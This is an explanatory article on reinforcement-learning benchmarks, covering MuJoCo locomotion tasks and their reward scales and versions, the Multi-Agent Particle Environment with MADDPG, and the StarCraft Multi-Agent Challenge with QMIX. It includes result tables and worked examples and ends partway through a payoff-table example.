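Each action is a list of torques, and each torque can take any value within its limits, so an agent can't compare all possible actions one by one, as DQN does with joystick moves. Two algorithms from 2018, TD3 and SAC, instead train one network to estimate the return from an action and another, the policy, to produce actions with high estimated returns. Both became standard baselines for these tasks.

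HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, and falling doesn't end the episode, so its return measures almost nothing but forward speed. An agent that lands on its back can keep shuffling forward and collecting reward. Returns on HalfCheetah also vary a great deal from seed to seed.

### How to read a return of 3,000

Hopper's reward at each step is

r = 1 + Δx / 0.008 − 0.001 (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The 1 is the bonus for staying upright. Δx is how many metres the torso moved forward during the 0.008-second step, so the second term is the forward speed in metres per second. The last term is the control cost. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so this term subtracts at most 0.003 per step, or 3 points per episode, and has little effect on the score.

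A Hopper that balances on the spot for the full 1,000 steps earns a return of about 1,000. One that averages 2 m/s over a full episode covers 16 metres and earns 3,000, because each step gives 1 point for being upright and an average of 2 for speed. A Hopper that moves at 4 m/s and falls after 600 steps also earns 600 × 5 = 3,000. The return alone doesn't distinguish a steady gait from a fast, unstable one, and an average over episodes can mix the two.

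Percentage gains in score are misleading for the same reason. Going from 3,000 to 3,300 raises the score by 10%, but if neither policy falls, it raises the speed by 15%, from 2.0 to 2.3 m/s. The documentation lists a "reward threshold" of 3,800 for Hopper, which corresponds to 2.8 m/s.

In Humanoid the bonus is 5 points per step, so standing still for a whole episode earns almost 5,000. Forward speed adds only 1.25 points per step for each metre per second. An agent therefore has to walk at roughly 1 m/s to reach a return of 6,000 after control penalties, and five sixths of that return is the bonus.

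The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa and colleagues released in 2018, also runs on MuJoCo but avoids this problem by design. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a standard episode has 1,000 steps, so the maximum total reward is 1,000 in every task. Most rewards come from a function that gives 1 when a quantity is in the desired range and falls smoothly towards 0 outside it. In the suite's hopping task, the reward multiplies a term for the torso's height by a term for speed. The speed term rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 2 m/s and stays at 1 above that speed, so a robot that stands still earns no reward.

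Episodes in the Control Suite also don't end early when the robot falls. In the hopping task, the robot starts in a random pose, so the agent has to learn to get up as well as hop. Scores share a common scale, which makes it reasonable to average them over tasks, although 500 points in a hard task may be a much greater achievement than 900 in an easy one. The suite's tasks differ enough from Gym's that some model-based methods succeed on Gym and fail on the Control Suite.

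### How little some of the tasks demand

To test whether the Gym tasks need neural networks, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017). In a linear policy, each torque is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. Such a policy has 36 parameters for Hopper, compared with about 70,000 for a typical network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They adjusted the weights with a natural policy gradient, which takes account of how strongly each weight affects the agent's behaviour.

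A year later Mania, Guy and Recht went further in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. Their method doesn't compute a gradient of the policy or estimate the value of any action. It starts with a matrix of weights set to zero and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a number of random changes to the matrix.
2. For each change, run one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted.
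3. Keep the changes for which at least one of the two episodes went well.
4. Move the matrix along each of these changes, in proportion to the difference between its two returns.

The full method also rescales the observations to similar ranges and adjusts its step size according to how much the returns vary.

The table rounds returns to the nearest hundred. The first two columns come from Rajeswaran and colleagues, and the neural network was trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The random search column shows the best average return that Mania and colleagues found over all their seeds and settings, so a typical run did worse.

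| Task | Linear policy | Neural network (TRPO) | Random search, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,100 | 4,800 | 6,700 |
| Walker2d | 5,200 | 5,600 | 11,400 |
| Ant | 4,600 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,400 | 6,500 | 11,600 |

Mania and colleagues report that their random search method used at most a fifteenth of the computation of the fastest competing model-free method. But on Humanoid, the largest body, it needed on the order of 100,000 episodes to reach a return of 6,000, whereas recent papers usually train for a million steps, or 1,000 full episodes.

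The survival bonus also caused trouble for random search, which tended to settle on policies that stood still for 1,000 steps in tasks with the bonus. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted it during training. Some of their successful humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards, since the reward is based on distance in one direction, however the body covers it.

A high return on these tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent needed a complicated policy. The results also weaken any claim that a new neural-network method is valuable because it learns to hop in Hopper, but they don't show that neural networks are useless for control. A linear policy works here partly because the observations are already the right quantities, joint angles and velocities. A weighted sum of pixels would be unlikely to do as well. Neural networks also now score much higher than linear policies on some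 of the same tasks. In a 2023 comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, TD3 reached about 10,600 on HalfCheetah after a million steps. Their newer algorithm, TD7, reached about 17,400, which is more than twice the best result of random search.

### Which Ant?

A paper that reports a score on "Ant" needs to give the version to identify the task, because the MuJoCo tasks have changed over time. Gym released versions 0 and 1 in 2016 and versions 2 and 3 in 2018. Version 4 moved the tasks to a new interface after DeepMind had bought MuJoCo. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announced version 5, which fixes many old bugs. Gymnasium still includes versions 2 to 4 so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

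The best-known bug concerns contact forces. In versions 2 and 3, Ant's observations included the external forces on its parts, and its reward included a penalty for large ones. With newer releases of the simulator, these forces were always zero. Users raised the problem in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, and one of them pointed out that the reward of both Ant and Humanoid now depended on which MuJoCo release a researcher had installed. The older Gym documentation recommended going back to the earlier simulator. Since then, the default has changed twice more:

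| Ant set-up | Observations | Contact forces observed | Contact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 or v3, older simulator | 111 | yes | yes |
| v2 or v3, newer simulator | 111 | 84 constant zeros | always 0 |
| v4, default | 27 | no | no |
| v5, default | 105 | yes | yes |

The missing penalty changes Ant's return very little. In v5 the software clips each force to between −1 and 1 and multiplies the sum of their squares by 0.0005, so the penalty can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points per episode. The change to the observations probably matters more, because an agent with 105 inputs faces a different learning problem from one with 27.

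Other tasks also changed between versions. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, one foot had a friction of 1.9 and the other 0.9. Both have 1.9 in v5, so the foot that used to slide now needs more force to move. Humanoid's contact penalty was always zero in v4. Its body also changed slightly in Gym release 0.21 while the version number stayed the same, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after that release are not comparable. An older *Humanoid* page lists 376 observations, 28 more than in v5, but the extra entries were always zero. Older versions also gave the survival bonus on the step in which the robot fell. With the default settings, this added only one point per episode in Hopper, though the Farama Foundation reports that fixing it made learning faster.

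According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation, even the same task version can behave slightly differently between releases of the engine, because the processor adds numbers in a different order and the rounding errors differ. These differences should average out over enough seeds, but differences in friction or observations won't, so a baseline copied from an older paper is only useful if its task version matches.

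### Scores now, and harder bodies

Running faster always earns more in these tasks, so the Farama Foundation uses "solve" loosely when it says that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of them. There is still room for higher scores on HalfCheetah, where TD7's 17,400 points correspond to a speed of a little over 17 m/s. Hopper has much less room, with scores of around 3,700 to 3,900 in 2017 and 2018, close to the documentation's threshold, but a good new algorithm can still do badly on it.

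*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR.Q, an algorithm that learns a compact description of each state and action by predicting the next state, then uses that description for ordinary value learning. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 73 tasks from Gym, the Control Suite and HumanoidBench, with ten seeds and the same settings for every task. DR.Q matched or beat strong baselines on average but did poorly on Hopper-v4, which they suspect is a side effect of the shared settings. They report Gym results as a multiple of TD3's score because Gym scores have no natural maximum.

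DR.Q's developers emphasise its gains on other tasks. It scored 15.5% higher than the baseline SimBaV2 on seven Control Suite tasks with dog and humanoid bodies, and was, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to average more than 700 out of 1,000 in making the dog run within a million steps. None of the methods achieved a meaningful score within a million steps on one old task, making the suite's humanoid run from camera images alone. An earlier algorithm, DrQ-v2, needed 15 million steps.

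HumanoidBench, from 2024, has 27 tasks built around the Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid robot, with dexterous hands added. The agent has to handle objects as well as walk. On the tasks with hands, DR.Q outperformed the baseline FoG by 58.9%. The hands add many observations and motors that matter little for walking or running. Lyu and colleagues found that performance generally fell, especially on HumanoidBench, when they removed the part of DR.Q meant to pick out the relevant information. A benchmark with a more complex body can therefore test how well an agent picks out what is relevant, which Hopper can't do with only 11 numbers in each observation.

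*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) changes the robot's goal as well as its body. It includes models of real four-legged robots, such as the Unitree Go1 and Boston Dynamics Spot, and of several humanoids. In the "joystick" tasks, the robot has to follow commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, so a policy that can only sprint in one direction would fail.

*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on imitation and provides recorded human movements adapted to nine humanoid robots. Rewarding an agent for following such a recording rules out most of the odd gaits that a reward for speed allows. The benchmark also includes four-legged robots and models of the human body, some driven by simulated muscles. It runs many copies of the environment on one consumer graphics card, reaching up to 730,000 steps per second. At that rate, simulating a standard million-step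 run takes less than two seconds, so sample efficiency matters less when training only in simulation, though it still matters for learning on a physical robot.

### Do the policies work on real robots?

The older MuJoCo robot models were never meant to be built. The Farama Foundation says they date from around 2012 and are not realistic. Ant, for example, is 75 centimetres tall but weighs only 911 grams. There is no real Hopper to check a score against, so the tasks provide no direct evidence about robots.

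Policies trained in the newer suites have run on physical robots. *MuJoCo Playground* trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Go1, which followed joystick commands, recovered from falls and did handstands. Joystick policies also worked on three humanoids: the Berkeley Humanoid, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Al-Hafez and colleagues used a policy that updated its commands 50 times a second to make a physical AgiBot X2 Ultra perform a 43-second whole-body movement.

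Their training for the X2 Ultra used domain randomisation, which varies simulated properties such as friction and limb mass so that the policy learns to handle a range of values. The real robot then only has to fall within that range. This also makes Todorov's unanswered question about the contact model's accuracy less important, since the policy can't rely on one exact version of the model.

These demonstrations show that MuJoCo's physics is good enough to train useful controllers when the robot model is realistic and the training includes enough variation. They don't show that an algorithm with a higher Hopper or HalfCheetah return would produce a better controller for the Go1. Testing that would mean training several algorithms on both the old tasks and a realistic robot model, then comparing their rankings on the old tasks with their rankings on the hardware. Version 5 of the Gym tasks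 makes the simulated half of this test easier, because researchers can load a model of the Go1 into Ant's environment. They then have to change the permitted height and the control cost to suit the new body, and the score can't be compared with published scores for Ant.

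## What do the Particle World tasks measure?

Atari and MuJoCo tasks have a single learner. In the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), also called Particle World, a few agents, represented as discs on a plane, learn at the same time, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The physics and observations are simple, so most of the difficulty comes from the other agents. A score measures how well an algorithm handles one small coordination problem, such as dividing up targets or agreeing on what a signal means. In the competitive tasks, the score can be interpreted only if the opponent is known.

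### From invented languages to a benchmark

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, built the world to study how language might arise from agents' need for it. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to a particular landmark. At every step it could broadcast one symbol from a vocabulary of 20 with no preset meanings. During training the agents settled on symbols for actions, landmark colours and one another. Agents trained without symbols could only head for the middle of the landmarks, and their average test reward was −0.92, compared with −0.39 for agents with symbols.

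In the same year, Lowe, Wu and colleagues, including Mordatch and Abbeel, adapted this world to test a new algorithm, MADDPG, in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). The new version let agents differ in what they could see and do, and it added games with opponents. They also published the code, and its scenarios became the benchmark.

An agent moves by pushing itself in some direction. In Mordatch and Abbeel's version, each step of 0.1 time units updates the velocity v and position p of a disc as follows:

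v ← 0.5 v + 0.1 (u + f)

p ← p + 0.1 v

Here u is the agent's push and f is the force from any collision. The factor 0.5 is the damping. Under a constant push of 1, a disc's speed rises from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and levels off at 0.2. When the push stops, the speed halves at every step. An agent can quickly learn to steer such a disc, which is much easier than making Hopper hop.

Observations are short lists of numbers. For the three-agent task Simple Spread, *MASTARS* (2026) lists the agent's velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and other agents relative to it, which makes 14 numbers in all. A message is a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, so an agent with three possible messages might send (0, 1, 0). *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual set-up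 as five movement actions (left, right, up, down and stay still) and episodes of 25 steps.

### Four small problems

In Simple Spread, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into one another. The agents can see everything but can't communicate, so the problem is deciding which agent goes to which landmark.

Speaker-Listener isolates communication. The speaker can't move and sees only the colour of the goal landmark. The listener can move and sees all three landmarks, but not which one is the goal. Both receive a reward that decreases as the listener gets farther from the goal. The speaker has three possible messages, and the pair has to agree on which message stands for which landmark.

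In Simple Reference, both agents move and send messages. Each sees the other's goal, so both have to learn to speak and listen at the same time. The channel is also wider, with ten possible symbols according to Tessera and colleagues.

In Simple Tag, three slow predators chase one faster prey around obstacles, and all three earn a reward whenever one of them touches it. The prey loses points for being touched and for leaving the area. A predator that runs straight at the prey will usually fail to catch it, so the team has to cut off the prey's escape.

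Papers use different names for the same scenarios, and sometimes the wrong ones. In another task from Lowe and colleagues, "physical deception", two agents try to keep an adversary from learning which of two landmarks is the goal. Later papers call this task Simple Adversary. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "physical deception" for Spread, which has no adversary.

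### One step of Simple Spread

The team's reward in Spread is minus the sum, over the landmarks, of the distance to the nearest agent, with a further penalty for collisions. Suppose the landmarks are at P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1). The discs are 0.3 wide, and each collision costs 1 point. Agent A is at (0, 0.4), B at (1, 0.25) and C at (1, 0), exactly on Q. The distances are:

| | P | Q | R |
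|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** | 1.08 | **0.60** |
| B | 1.03 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.00 | **0.00** | 1.41 |

The nearest agent to each landmark is in bold. B and C are 0.25 apart, so they are colliding. All three agents receive the same reward of −(0.40 + 0.00 + 0.60) − 1 = −2.0.

Each agent now moves by 0.1. A moves down towards P, B moves up and away from C, and C moves right, off its landmark. The nearest distances become 0.30, 0.10 and 0.70, and the collision ends. The new reward is −1.1, an improvement of 0.9 for every agent.

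Only B's move raised the reward, adding 1 point by ending the collision. It also brought B closer to R, the landmark nobody is covering, but this did not change the reward because A is still nearer to R. A's move added 0.1 at P and subtracted 0.1 at R. C's move lowered the team's reward by 0.1, and without it the reward would have been −1.0. Yet C's reward rose by 0.9 just after it left its landmark, so a learner that knows only its own action and the reward will become more likely to leave again.

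This is the credit-assignment problem. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes it as every agent having to deduce its own contribution from the team's reward. The effects of the other agents' moves should average out over many episodes, but this takes longer in a larger team. Lowe and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the team earns a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single try moves the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, and otherwise the agents learn nothing from it. That probability is 1 in 8 for three agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten.

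### What MADDPG found

A second problem for agents that learn independently is that the other agents keep changing their policies. A message that worked earlier in training may fail later because the listener now responds to it differently, and old experience in a replay memory becomes misleading.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) addresses both problems with centralised training. Each agent has its own critic, which estimates that agent's return from the observations and actions of all the agents. In the example above, C's critic would receive B's move as an input and could learn that the gain came from that move. Given all the agents' actions, what happens next no longer depends on how the others' policies have changed. Because each agent has a separate critic, the method also works when agents have opposing rewards.

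The clearest result came from Speaker-Listener. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG, and in 32.0% when each agent learned independently with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. With four other independent methods, including DQN, the rate was between 13.6% and 24.8%. Lowe and colleagues observed that these listeners learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. If the speaker sends the right message but the listener goes the wrong way, both are penalised, so neither has an incentive to keep trying.

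MADDPG's advantage was much smaller in Spread. With three agents, it had 44% fewer collisions per episode than DDPG (0.209 against 0.375), but its distance to the landmarks was only 5% lower. With six agents, the distances were practically the same (3.345 and 3.350). These figures come from three seeds, compared with ten for Speaker-Listener.

### What later comparisons changed

Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on four MPE tasks, with five seeds each. They tuned each algorithm's settings on Speaker-Listener and used the same settings for the other tasks. The table gives the highest average return each of six algorithms reached during training. Higher is better, so negative returns are better the closer they are to zero.

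| Algorithm | Speaker-Listener | Spread | Adversary | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | −18.4 | −132.6 | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| Independent A2C | −12.6 | −134.4 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Independent PPO | −13.1 | −133.9 | 12.2 | 19.4 |
| MADDPG | −13.6 | −141.7 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| MAPPO | −10.7 | −133.5 | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| QMIX | −11.6 | −126.6 | 9.7 | 31.2 |

A2C is a simple policy-gradient method with a critic. QMIX uses another network to combine the agents' separate value estimates into a single estimate for the team.

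MADDPG scored lower than all three independent learners on Spread, Adversary and Tag, though the gap with Q-learning on Adversary is within the margin of error. Part of the explanation is that A2C and PPO trained for longer. Because they can't reuse old experience, Papoudakis and colleagues gave them, and MAPPO, 20 million steps instead of 2 million. But independent Q-learning had the same 2 million steps as MADDPG. MADDPG's method of improving the policy assumes continuous actions, so it needs an approximation when actions are discrete, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its low scores to that approximation.

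The original finding has the most support on tasks where information is hidden. On Speaker-Listener, independent Q-learning scored slightly below −17, roughly the return that Papoudakis and colleagues associate with a poor solution where learning tends to get stuck. MAPPO and QMIX, which train centrally, did best. The other MPE tasks in the comparison are fully observable, so a central critic adds little information, and independent learners are competitive.

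Yu and colleagues make a stronger case for simpler methods. They tuned MADDPG and QMIX as thoroughly as their own PPO versions and ran ten seeds on Spread, Reference and Speaker-Listener. MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX on all three and better than MADDPG on Speaker-Listener, with a similar number of steps. Independent PPO, which never uses information from other agents, ended only slightly lower on the two communication tasks. So independent learning can succeed on Speaker-Listener, and the failures of 2017 were partly due to the particular algorithms, their settings or the length of training, which was only 625,000 steps (25,000 episodes of 25 steps each).

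### A score needs an opponent

In a Pong game against the console, the opponent is always the same program. In Simple Tag the prey may be learning too. Lowe and colleagues paired predators and prey trained with each algorithm and counted the touches per episode:

| Speed and training of the prey | Touches by MADDPG predators | Touches by DDPG predators |
|---|---|---|
| 30% faster, trained with MADDPG | 11.0 | 10.3 |
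| 30% faster, trained with DDPG | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| 100% faster, trained with MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.298 |
| 100% faster, trained with DDPG | 0.405 | 0.321 |

MADDPG predators scored 11.0 or 16.1 depending on the prey. The choice of prey can even change which predators rank higher. DDPG predators did better than MADDPG predators against the faster MADDPG prey but worse against the faster DDPG prey. A return from training predators and prey together is no more informative, because it can stay flat while both sides improve. Researchers therefore need to name the opponent and preferably test against several.

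Papoudakis and colleagues instead trained all the agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, froze the prey, and used it in every test. This makes Tag a purely cooperative task with comparable scores, but the scores measure skill against that one prey. The prey had learned to escape from MADDPG predators, which may have put MADDPG at a disadvantage in the table above.

A policy can also become too specialised to the opponent it trained with. Lowe and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each side several policies and picking one at random for each episode. In the deception task, an adversary trained this way held the goal for 5.55 steps per episode against a team trained with a single policy per agent, compared with 4.25 for an adversary trained with a single policy.

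### Which Simple Spread?

Several versions of the code are in use. *PettingZoo* (2020) presents a library that provides a common interface to many multi-agent environments, including MPE. The library's particle tasks have since moved to a separate package, MPE2. In *JaxMARL* (2023), Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues rewrote the particle tasks in JAX, a system for running Python code on graphics cards.

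Returns on Spread can differ between versions by a constant factor. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, QMIX's return of −126.6 is −5.06 per step, or −1.69 when divided by three agents. This is close in size to the distance of 1.77 that Lowe and colleagues report for MADDPG, so the software probably added the same team reward once for each agent. Counting it once would give about −42 for the same play. PettingZoo's Spread changes the reward itself. By default, it gives half the weight to the shared distance term and half to each agent's own collisions, so the agents' rewards are no longer identical.

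The JAX version is a faithful copy of PettingZoo's. Rutherford and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with random actions in each scenario and found that every observation and reward matched to within 0.0001. They also use the same version numbers, so "Simple Spread V3" should mean the same task in both. This match doesn't make either version comparable with the original code. Their library also includes a cooperative variant of Simple Tag, whose scores should be reported separately from those of the competitive game.

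### Are the tasks too small?

Most MPE experiments involve two to four agents, 25 steps and a reward at every step. Success in them is weak evidence that a method will work with large teams, long tasks or rare rewards. In MADDPG's own results on Spread, its small advantage in distance disappeared when the team grew from three agents to six. Rutherford and colleagues call MPE and SMAC the two most used environments in the field, but leave MPE out of the minimal sets they recommend for testing new methods.

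The tasks' small size also makes them useful, because they run quickly. A step of Spread took 0.44 milliseconds on the computer that Papoudakis and colleagues used, while steps in their StarCraft tasks took between 0.78 and 2.49 milliseconds. On a graphics card, training is fast enough for researchers to run hundreds of seeds. Rutherford and colleagues completed 1,024 training runs of QMIX on Spread in 198 seconds, whereas a single run with an older library took 70 minutes.

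Researchers can also change one feature and see how behaviour changes. Mordatch and Abbeel turned off their agents' symbols but let them see where others were looking, and the agents began to point with their gaze. When gaze was hidden too, an agent led its partner to the goal by going there itself. When the partner couldn't see the other agent at all, that agent pushed it to the goal. It would be difficult to isolate causes this cleanly in StarCraft. Failures are also easy to see. *MASTARS* plots artificial Spread data in which two agents head for the same landmark and landmarks that should be fixed move. The tasks are small but not trivial, since MPE was the only suite to meet every criterion in the 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues.

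MPE is therefore better suited to testing whether a mechanism works than to showing that one method is better in general. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, reward an agent for actions that change its teammates' future positions in a way that helps the team. They report an average improvement of 26.9% over earlier methods on three MPE tasks, with five seeds. Every method in that comparison was built on MADDPG, which did worse than simple independent learners on most of the tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues tried. The result is good evidence that the extra reward helps MADDPG agents coordinate, but it doesn't show whether the reward would help a well-tuned MAPPO on the same tasks. The method did also improve on MAPPO in StarCraft, where the average gain over earlier methods was 10.1%.

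## What does the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge measure?

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) measures how often a team of agents wins small battles against a fixed, simple opponent. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only the area around it. SMAC was hard when it appeared in 2019, but several well-tuned algorithms now win more than 90% of battles on most of the original scenarios.

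### Battles without the rest of the game

A full game of StarCraft II combines fighting with gathering resources and constructing buildings. Each player controls hundreds of units and has incomplete information about the opponent, according to *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a platform for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaStar surpassed professional players at the full game. It was a central controller, a single agent that commands the whole army, as a human player does.

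Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, kept only the fighting and gave every unit its own agent. They write that SMAC is not meant for training agents to play the full game, so a high SMAC score does not show progress towards AlphaStar's result. They also removed some of the help the game gives players. Normally an idle unit shoots back when an enemy attacks it. In SMAC, the agents' units do nothing without an order, while the enemy units still shoot back automatically.

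The opponent is weaker than its official setting, "very difficult", implies. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter re-creation of SMAC, describes a test on three scenarios in which the agents picked random actions and only the difficulty level changed, with the random seed held constant. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. The paper concludes that the game's built-in AI never gives the enemy units orders. Each map contains one command, which sends the enemies towards the agents' starting area and makes them attack whatever they meet on the way. Samvelyan and colleagues had reported that the difficulty level does affect how the enemies fight, but that is hard to reconcile with identical rewards.

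### One step of a battle

In the scenario 5m_vs_6m, the agents control five marines, soldiers that shoot from a distance, against six enemy marines. Each of the agents' marines can see 9 map units in every direction and receives the distance, relative position and remaining health of every enemy and teammate in that range.

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 55 numbers in this observation. Four show which directions are open, five describe each of the six enemies and four teammates, and one is the marine's own health. The numbers for units outside the circle are zero, so a marine can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. During training, the algorithm may also use the full state, which has 98 numbers and covers all 11 marines.

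Each marine has 12 actions: move in one of four directions, attack one of the six enemies, stop, or do nothing. Dead marines can only do nothing, and living marines can't choose that action. A marine can see an enemy 8 units away but can attack only within a range of 6. At each step, the software gives the agent a list of the legal actions. All five marines act at once, and the game then runs briefly before the next decision. In *SLICR* (2026), a paper that uses a variant of SMAC, it runs for eight frames.

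The whole team receives the same reward, for which *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to:

reward = damage dealt + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the team has just won

A marine has 45 health, so the most the team can earn in 5m_vs_6m is 6 × 45 + 6 × 10 + 200 = 530. The software rescales the rewards so that this maximum becomes about 20. A team that kills five enemies and then loses earns at least 225 + 50 = 275, or 10.4 on the new scale. It can therefore collect more than half the maximum return in every battle and still have a win rate of zero. The reward includes no penalty for damage the team takes, although losing marines reduces the damage it can deal.

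To measure the win rate, Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles without random exploration. A battle that ran out of time counted as a defeat. They repeated the training with five seeds and reported the median. With 32 battles, the win rate in a single test is always a multiple of 1/32. A team that loses one battle scores 96.9%, which is why that number appears so often in SMAC tables.

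### How five marines can beat six

The most important tactic is focused fire, in which the whole team attacks one enemy until it dies. A marine's shot removes 6 health, so a kill takes eight shots. Suppose for simplicity that none of the agents' five marines dies. If each shoots at a different enemy, all five targets die in the eighth volley, and the six enemies have fired 48 shots by then. If the team kills its targets one at a time, the first dies in the second volley and the fifth in the eighth. The enemies fire only 34 shots in that time because fewer of them are left to shoot after each kill.

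Getting the full benefit requires close coordination. The first volley delivers five of the eight shots needed, so only three marines should fire at the same target in the second. The other two should shoot at the next enemy, or they waste their shots. The marines choose at the same moment and can't talk to one another, so they have to learn a shared rule for who switches.

A badly wounded marine can also survive and return to the fight if it first steps back out of range. Its attackers then have to choose another target or walk after it, and they can't shoot while walking. These finer points matter a great deal in some scenarios. A simple script that concentrates all fire on the nearest enemy won 90% of battles in 2s3z, an easy scenario with equal armies, but none in 5m_vs_6m.

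### What the hard scenarios demand

Samvelyan and colleagues sorted SMAC's 14 scenarios into easy, hard and super hard according to how well the algorithms of 2019 did. The table describes eight of them. Stalkers and Hydralisks shoot from a distance, while Zealots and the small, fast Zerglings have to get close to attack.

| Scenario | Agents' team | Enemies | Level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
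| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | easy | keeping enemy Zealots away from the Stalkers |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | hard | precise control while outnumbered |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | hard | a long fighting retreat |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | hard | up to 70 actions for each agent |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | super hard | different roles, including a healer |
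| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | super hard | coordinating a large team |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | super hard | finding a winning strategy at all |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | super hard | blocking a narrow passage together |

In 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers have to "kite" the Zealots, which means retreating, turning to shoot and retreating again before the Zealots reach them. This takes at least 100 steps, so the reward for winning comes long after the moves that made it possible. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a memory of earlier observations to learn kiting. Agents without one did well on 3s5z, an easier scenario.

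In the corridor scenario, the Zealots have to stand side by side in a gap so that the Zerglings can't surround them. Agents that start with random moves rarely line up this way by chance, and Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that exploration was the main obstacle in many of the super hard scenarios.

Not everyone uses the same labels. *QSIM* (2026) lists 3s5z as hard, although it was one of the five easy scenarios in 2019.

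### How QMIX works

QMIX, the algorithm most closely tied to SMAC, is slightly older than the benchmark. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, tested it on a set of StarCraft II battles, and much the same team released SMAC a year later. QMIX deals with the credit-assignment problem by learning a separate value for each agent's actions while training all of them on the team's reward:

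1. Each agent's network takes in the latest observation and the agent's last action, and it has a memory of earlier ones. It outputs a value Qₐ for every action the agent could take.
2. A "mixing network" combines the values of the actions that the agents chose into one number, Q_tot, which estimates the team's return.
3. The algorithm compares Q_tot with a target, the team's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, as in DQN. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the error.
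4. After training, researchers discard the mixing network. Each agent picks the legal action with its own highest value.

The last step works only if the agents' separate choices also give the highest Q_tot. QMIX guarantees this with a monotonicity condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, Q_tot. If every agent picks its own best action, no other combination can therefore have a higher Q_tot. A living marine in 5m_vs_6m has up to 11 legal actions, so the team has up to 11⁵ = 161,051 joint actions, but QMIX can find the one with the highest Q_tot by comparing at most 55 individual values.

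QMIX enforces the condition by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce these weights from the full state of the battle. The state can therefore change how much each agent's value counts, and it can do so in any way because the condition restricts only the effect of the agents' values.

An earlier method, VDN, adds the agents' values together. Rashid and colleagues used a two-step game to show how this can lead to a worse choice. In the first step, one agent chooses between two payoff tables. In the second step, each agent chooses A or B. The first table gives the team 7 whatever they choose. The second gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of two separate values can reproduce the second table's payoffs. VDN estimated the best result in that table at 6.51, so it chose the first table and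 received 7. QMIX correctly estimated the best result at 8 and chose the second table.

QMIX has limits of its own. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this payoff table for two agents:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
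| **First agent: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **First agent: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

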